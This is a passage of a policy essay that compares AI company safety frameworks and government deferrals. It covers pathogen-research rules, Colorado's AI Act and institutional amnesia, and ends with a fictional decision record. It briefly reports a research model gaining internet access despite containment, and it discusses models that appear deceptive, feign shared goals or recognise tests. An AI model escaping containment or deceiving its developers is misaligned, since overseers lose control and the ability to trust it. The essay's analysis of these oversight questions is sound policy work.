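OpenAI has also paused training, which Anthropic's policy no longer promises to do. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to Axios, OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August.

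The September pause was easier to act on because it was prompted by an incident rather than a capability evaluation score. Everybody involved could see that the containment had failed, OpenAI could name the repairs it needed, and an eleven-day pause was far less disruptive than an open-ended halt. Pausing in response to an index that showed progress at 1.97 times the old rate would have been harder. But an incident reveals a problem only after something has gone wrong, and this one happened to be harmless enough to learn from.

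The repairs are closer to an engineered response than anything in the written frameworks. OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review at each step as a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. It has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, but how heavy that burden is depends on who judges the argument, and the judge is not independent when a company approves its own safety cases.

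### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's framework includes an explicit buffer, an alert threshold below each critical capability level that models are meant to reach some time before the level itself. In spring 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. The company judged that the model had not reached the critical level but that a successor might within months, so it tested more often and sped up work on protections. That August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind released it with extra safeguards.

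This kind of alert requires Google DeepMind to do very little, which is probably why the company was willing to declare it. It also resembles the two-stage trigger suggested earlier, in which officials prepare at a low score and impose restrictions at a higher one. It is unclear whether the company would be as frank about the second stage. Its framework presents many of the protections as recommendations for the whole industry, so the company, like its two rivals, has left itself room to do less if others do less.

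### Company commitments and government deferrals compared

The table shows scores for Anthropic's research threshold, as it stood in November 2026, on seven parts, each rated from 0 (missing) to 2 (complete). The parts and scale are the same as those used for the American decision on open weights.

| Part | Anthropic's research threshold | Score | US open-weights policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The pace of progress in overall capabilities, which shows up late and varies with the method | 1 | 1 |
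| Threshold | Twice the earlier pace, with a worked example | 2 | 0 |
| Monitor | Staff with full access to the data, and an outside check by METR | 2 | 1 |
| Response | Security work, logging and reports; a delay only if rivals' conduct allows it | 1 | 1 |
| Actor with authority | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | 2 | 0 |
| Deadline | A Risk Report every three to six months, but no date for the protections | 1 | 0 |
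| Written record | Every version of the policy and a log of changes, but not the forecasts behind the determination | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 10 | 5 |

Anthropic does better mainly because a company can measure its own models and give orders to its own staff, while NTIA had neither power over the developers it was worried about. The British promise to legislate once ministers understood the risks would score worse than Anthropic's threshold for the same reason, even with an able institute supporting it. Governments score higher only on explaining their reasoning, which NTIA published in full because it had no trade secrets to protect.

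The scores are closest on the response, where the company's advantages should have mattered most. Anthropic can halt a training run far more easily than a government can pass a law. In November 2026, it had determined that it had met a defined threshold, and its officers had the power to act, but its policy called only for better security and another report.

The two kinds of promise also weaken differently. American officials never filled in the thresholds in NTIA's plan to monitor open models, though they didn't withdraw the plan. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, each approved by its board and listed in a public log. Anyone can therefore see exactly which promise Anthropic dropped and when, which NTIA's readers cannot do with its plan. But the board that approves the changes answers to the company the policy is supposed to limit, and no outsider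 can make Anthropic keep the old version.

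## Why deferred decisions start again from scratch

Anthropic's change log lets readers see how the company's thresholds changed. Governments rarely leave such a record, and when they return to a question they put off, the new discussion often has little connection to what officials decided before.

A deferred decision restarts when the question returns and the earlier evidence, thresholds and reasoning play no part in settling it. A government that studies the old findings and then reaches the opposite conclusion has changed its mind, and that does not count as a restart. An auditor can compare the new decision with the old one and look for these signs:

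- The new document cites the old one only to repeal it, or does not cite it at all.
- Key terms have new definitions, and nobody explains how they relate to the old ones.
- Officials commission a study of a question that an earlier study answered.
- A deadline or review date passed without anyone announcing a result.
- Nobody identifies what has changed since the last decision.

The last sign is the strongest evidence, because officials who have used the earlier reasoning can easily point to the part that no longer holds. British ministers, for example, went from waiting for better understanding to fearing the loss of access to models, but never announced that the first condition no longer applied. Missing citations are weaker evidence, since officials may have read the old work without mentioning it.

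### Seven possible causes

A deferred decision may start again from scratch because the original decision defined no trigger for revisiting it. People who disagree about whether the evidence has become worrying must then first agree on what would count as worrying, repeating their earlier argument. Officials may also have left no usable record of their reasoning, so their successors can't build on it even if they want to.

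Other causes are institutional. A government may close or rename the responsible body, which scatters the staff and can leave nobody with the job of raising the question again. An election may bring in ministers who want to look different from the previous government and feel no duty to keep its promises.

The subject itself can also change. Once models saturate a test, officials need a new indicator, and a threshold set on the old scale may mean nothing on the new one. A new coalition may reframe the issue so that the old evidence is no longer relevant. The House chairs did this when they moved from asking whether anyone should publish dangerous weights to asking whose models American companies use. People may also gradually accept what would once have alarmed them. Each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, so no single release prompts a reaction, and by the time the question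 returns, people have come to see a higher level of capability as normal.

### What research on institutional memory has found

Scholars of public administration use the term "institutional amnesia" for a government's failure to recall and use what it once knew. In *Institutional Amnesia*, Pollitt (2000) distinguishes four forms: officials may never record a decision, may lose the record, may be unable to retrieve it quickly, or may have it available but not think to use it. A senior European Commission official told him that the Commission had plenty of analyses in its archives but staff had no time to consult them. Ambitious officials there changed jobs about every three years, and some newcomers did not know the archives existed.

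Alastair Stark, who studies public policy at the University of Queensland, examined what became of the lessons from four public inquiries into floods in England, an earthquake in New Zealand, bushfires in Australia and the SARS outbreak in Ontario. He drew on 100 interviews with ministers, officials and public sector leaders, according to *Why government agencies forget* (2019), a summary by the Australia and New Zealand School of Government. Interviewees most often blamed staff turnover and restructuring for the loss of lessons. Departments close to political leaders lost lessons fastest because ambitious officials passed through quickly, while expert agencies kept them best because specialists stayed. This is a bad sign for AI policy, where the specialists tend to work at testing bodies, but ministers' offices and the White House make the big decisions.

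Some of the forgetting was deliberate. Stark (2024), in *Institutional Amnesia in Government*, adds that politicians can reshape a half-forgotten past more easily than a well-remembered one. He also describes how officials lose what researchers call the "why" rationale: they still follow a procedure but can no longer explain it. A threshold is similarly easy to discard when no one can explain why it was set.

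This research is better at suggesting mechanisms than at measuring them. Pollitt admitted that nobody could estimate the extent of the problem because "the research has not been done", and nine years later his *Bureaucracies Remember, Post-Bureaucratic Organizations Forget?* (2009) still treated the link between modern management and forgetting as a hypothesis. Stark's interviewees had first-hand knowledge, but they may have blamed turnover because it is easy to see, and he had no comparison group of agencies that had kept their staff. All four of his cases followed disasters in countries with British-style parliaments. The newest work, *Memory and Institutional Amnesia in Government* (Stark, Gajurel and colleagues, 2026), also covers only such countries: Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Nobody has shown that American agencies forget for the same reasons.

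Stark also argues that some forgetting is useful, because new people are freer to try something different. A government that remembered every reason for an old threshold could keep that threshold even if it was a bad one.

### US policy on risky pathogen research

In 2012 scientists published experiments that made a deadly bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. Biologists call this gain-of-function research because it gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Supporters hope experiments on dangerous viruses will reveal which natural strains to prepare for, while critics fear that an altered virus will escape or that someone will release it.

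On 17 October 2014, after safety lapses at American laboratories, the federal government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. The pause reversed the usual default of a monitor-and-revisit policy, because the scientists had to wait while officials studied the risk. It would last until the government adopted a new policy, which it aimed to do within a year. The U.S. government (2014) allowed six months for an advisory board's study and a scientific conference, then three months to write the policy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, more than three years after it began.

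Later policy built on the work done during the pause. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, NIH commissioned an independent study of risks and benefits. The advisory board used the term "gain-of-function research of concern" for the few experiments risky enough to need extra oversight. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued guidance on 9 January 2017, eleven days before President Obama left office. The Department of Health and Human Services turned that guidance into a review framework under President Trump, so the process continued despite a change of president and party.

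The framework also carried over projects from the funding pause. HHS reports that in 2018 the new review panel received two projects that had lost their gain-of-function funding in 2014, along with analyses of their risks and benefits. The panel approved both with changes. It has reviewed only two other projects, in 2019 and 2024, and judged the riskiest work in each unacceptable.

GAO recommended in 2023 that HHS develop standard terms for deciding which proposals needed this review, but HHS had not done so by December 2025. Meanwhile, in May 2024, OSTP published another policy that merged the framework with a separate system for research that others could misuse, and gave laboratories a year to prepare. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* reviews the policies from 2012 to 2024 and identifies ambiguities as well as common features.

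The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace it within 120 days and to arrange a suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research". In the order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), he accused the Biden administration of insufficient oversight and of approving funding for research in China. The order lists requirements for a better policy, such as independent oversight and stronger enforcement, but does not assess the 2024 policy or mention the earlier studies. Institutions had already prepared for the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

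The 120 days ran out on 2 September 2025, and Reason (2025) reported later that month that no new policy had appeared. The administration released one on 28 July 2026, nearly 15 months after the order. For the second time, officials had suspended funding until they finished a policy and then taken more than three times as long as planned.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society and are likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. A single independent body reviews research that might produce one of these outcomes. By its own description, the policy moves from lists to an approach based on risk, so applying it depends heavily on judgement. Research has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome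 with "a non-trivial likelihood", which the policy does not quantify. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, said officials could apply the policy in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive".

This was a partial restart, since much of the content survived. The Congressional Research Service noted that the outcomes in Trump's order, which the 2026 policy largely repeats, resemble those in earlier policies. But the 2026 policy does not visibly carry over the earlier reasoning. It names its predecessors from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 only as policies it replaces, and it cites neither the advisory board's work nor the study of risks and benefits from the first pause. It also does not explain which of their conclusions no longer hold. Institutions that had prepared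 for the 2024 rules got 180 days to set up new review committees.

The policy also contains a new deferral. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biology. Scientists may generally use computer models to design new biological agents, as long as no foreign institution or person on a US list of concern is involved. OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor advances in AI and biology, but the policy sets no indicator, threshold or response for the group. OSTP must review the whole policy at least every four years, and the reviewers will first have to decide what the group should have been looking for.

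### Colorado's AI Act

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job or a loan. It would have required organisations using these systems to run risk-management programmes, assess each system's impact every year, and take reasonable steps to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". Governor Jared Polis signed the law but wanted the legislature to revisit it, and lawmakers began working on changes almost at once, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. In August 2025 they postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026.

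In April 2026, as the new date approached, xAI sued to block the law. The company called the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination unconstitutionally vague, CFO Dive reports. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The state's attorney general said he would not enforce the law that summer, and a Trump executive order was challenging state AI laws in general.

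Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May and gave it final approval on 12 May. Polis signed it two days later. It passed 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, so the new version had support well beyond the law's original critics.

SB 26-189 regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences important decisions about people. From January 2027, organisations must tell people when they are dealing with such a system, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). If a decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain the system's role within 30 days, and the person can ask for a human to review it. The new law drops the risk-management programmes, the annual assessments and every reference to algorithmic discrimination, though existing laws against discrimination still apply.

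Colorado's 2024 law, a process rule in Casper and colleagues' terms, never took effect, so nobody had to file an impact assessment under it. Legislators therefore replaced it before it could produce evidence of how much discrimination the assessments would uncover or what they would cost. The new law requires companies to keep compliance records for at least three years, which the attorney general can examine, but it does not require regular assessments.

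Colorado's replacement law was closer to a revision than a restart. The same governor signed both laws, Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez sponsored both, and people involved in the second knew the objections to the first. The weak point was the postponement. It delayed the first law's start by nearly five months without setting up a trial or specifying what finding would justify keeping the law, and it produced no evidence.

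### Which causes the two cases support

| Possible cause | Pathogen research | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| No defined trigger | Consistent: no policy set a measurable level of acceptable risk, and the key terms kept changing | Consistent: the postponement set a date but no test for keeping the law |
| Body closed or renamed | Against: OSTP led the work in 2017, 2024 and 2025–26 | Against: the attorney general was to enforce both laws |
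| New government | Mixed: the work survived the change of president in 2017 but not the one in 2025 | Against: the governor was the same |
| Indicators overtaken by technology | Little sign of it | Little sign of it |
| No usable record | Against: officials had years of published studies and policies | Against: many of the same people were involved |
| Issue reframed by a new coalition | Supported: attention moved from laboratory accidents towards national security and research abroad | Supported: the aim moved from preventing discrimination to informing consumers |
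| Gradual acceptance | Against: the rules became stricter | Unclear: the duties shrank, but for several possible reasons |

Reframing has the best support, but neither case separates it from other possible causes. In the pathogen case, three things came between the old approach and the new one: the COVID-19 pandemic, the new framing and the change of government. A new president is not enough to cause a restart, since after the 2017 handover Trump's first administration completed a process that Obama's had begun. But that process had left scientists without funding, which may have given officials an unusually strong reason to finish it. In Colorado, the lawsuit, the federal pressure and the governor's own doubts all pushed in the same direction within a few months.

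Neither case had a defined trigger, but most deferrals lack one, so the two cases do not show that a trigger would have prevented a restart. Medicare's funding warning has a precise trigger and has kept the same indicator for more than twenty years, even though presidents mostly ignore the warning. A trigger may therefore keep a question fixed without making anyone act on the answer.

The pathogen case also suggests that better archives might not solve the problem. It fits either Pollitt's fourth form of amnesia, in which officials have the records but don't use them, or Stark's deliberate kind, and the documents alone aren't enough to tell which.

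### What people would have promised in 2020

Gradual acceptance is hard to detect in either case, but it is the main worry behind an argument for retroactive if-then commitments. Supporters want AI companies to act as though they had made the promises people would have made in 2020. One example is a promise to pause if an AI system behaved in ways that looked deceptive, or pretended to share its developers' goals. Supporters think models have now done this or come close, so they argue that companies should pause at least until safety researchers agree on protections and the companies put them in place. An ambiguous result would be enough, because the promise would have been to stop when a system looked dangerous, without waiting for proof.

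The argument is useful because it compares today's models with a fixed point in the past, whereas people usually compare them with last year's. But nobody made these promises, and anyone reconstructing them in 2026 knows which milestones models have passed and can choose the ones that support a pause. An opponent could choose milestones that turned out to be harmless. A real promise from 2020 might also have included an escape clause or a narrower definition of deception, and nobody can know that now.

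People also knew less in 2020, and learning more can be a good reason to change a threshold. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, partly because it feared people would use it to mass-produce false news. It released the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. A permanent promise to stop at fluent machine-written text would have been a mistake, and the new evidence would have justified dropping it.

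To tell learning from moving the goalposts, an auditor can ask what new evidence has weakened the reason for the old threshold. In the earlier example, the ministry's 5 percent threshold for restricting a technology came from dividing a benefit of 10 by a possible harm of 200. Suppose a later minister wants to raise the threshold to 10 percent. If new tests show that the harm would be only 100, the same calculation gives 10 percent (10/100), and the minister has learned something. If the harm is still 200 but the benefit has risen to 20 because businesses have come to depend on the technology, the result is also 10 percent (20/200). But the ministry could have predicted that dependence and should have allowed for it when it chose 5 percent.

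A threshold that officials raise just after a model reaches it deserves more suspicion than one they raise a year earlier, although a near miss can also prompt people to examine the number properly. The auditor should then check whether the same kind of evidence, pointing the other way, would have lowered the threshold, and whether a model could realistically still reach the new one. Anthropic's move away from a fixed sixfold buffer could pass this test, because the company cited what it had learned about evaluations. Its withdrawal of the promise to pause does much worse, because the reason was foreseeable competition.

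Deception is a harder case. Models are getting better at recognising tests, which strengthens the original reason for worry. Supporters of continued development can answer that years of use have not produced a catastrophe. That is some evidence about the models used in those years, but it is weaker evidence about more capable ones, and it is weak if developers would have missed the deception that mattered.

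### A record that a successor can use

An auditor can apply this test only if someone wrote down the original reasons. The record should fit on one page, because busy newcomers don't read archives. An expert agency should keep it, since Stark found that such agencies have the best institutional memory. Someone outside the government's control should also hold a copy. In Victoria, an independent monitor helped ensure that the government followed through on the bushfire inquiry's recommendations.

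The pathogen case suggests that even a good record can go unread. Successors should therefore be required to publish which entries they reject and why, though they would remain free to change the policy.

The record below is for the invented ministry that promised to act if an AI model took over three of ten simulated company networks. All the details are fictional.

| Entry | What the ministry wrote on 3 May 2027 |
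|---|---|
| Question | Should developers have to add protections to models that can take over company networks? |
| Decision | Not yet. We will act on the trigger below. |
| Reasons for waiting | The best model takes over 1 network in 10. The protections would also block some useful security work. |
| Trigger | A model takes over 3 of 10 networks in the institute's quarterly test, with refusals off and five attempts at each, or its developer withholds it. |
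| Response | The minister orders the listed protections within one month. Developers then have eight months. |
| Why 3 | We think 8 would be dangerous. We allow for gains of 5 a year and a 12-month lag, including the wait for a test. 8 − 5 = 3. |
| Confidence | Low on the pace, which rests on two tests. Moderate on the 8, which four of our six outside experts supported. |
| Results so far | January 2027: 0. April 2027: 1. |
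| Strongest objection | The simulated networks have no human defenders, so the scores exaggerate the danger. |
| What would settle it | A test on defended networks, due by 1 November 2027. If models succeed less than half as often, we will reconsider the 8. |
| Other reasons to change the 3 | Raise it if we can respond faster. Lower it if models gain more than 5 networks a year. |
| Not reasons to change it | Businesses rely on the models, or other countries have no such rule. We expected both. |
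| Where the evidence is | Scores, test files and the experts' answers are at the institute, with copies in the national archive. |
| Who keeps this record | The institute. If it closes, the national auditor takes over the record and tells parliament that testing has stopped. |
| Next review | 3 May 2028, or as soon as any model takes over 8 networks. |

Suppose a model takes over three networks in late October 2027, and a minister who took office that summer objects that real companies have people defending their networks. The record shows that the ministry considered this objection in May and arranged a test to settle it. The result is due on 1 November, more than three weeks before the minister must issue the order.
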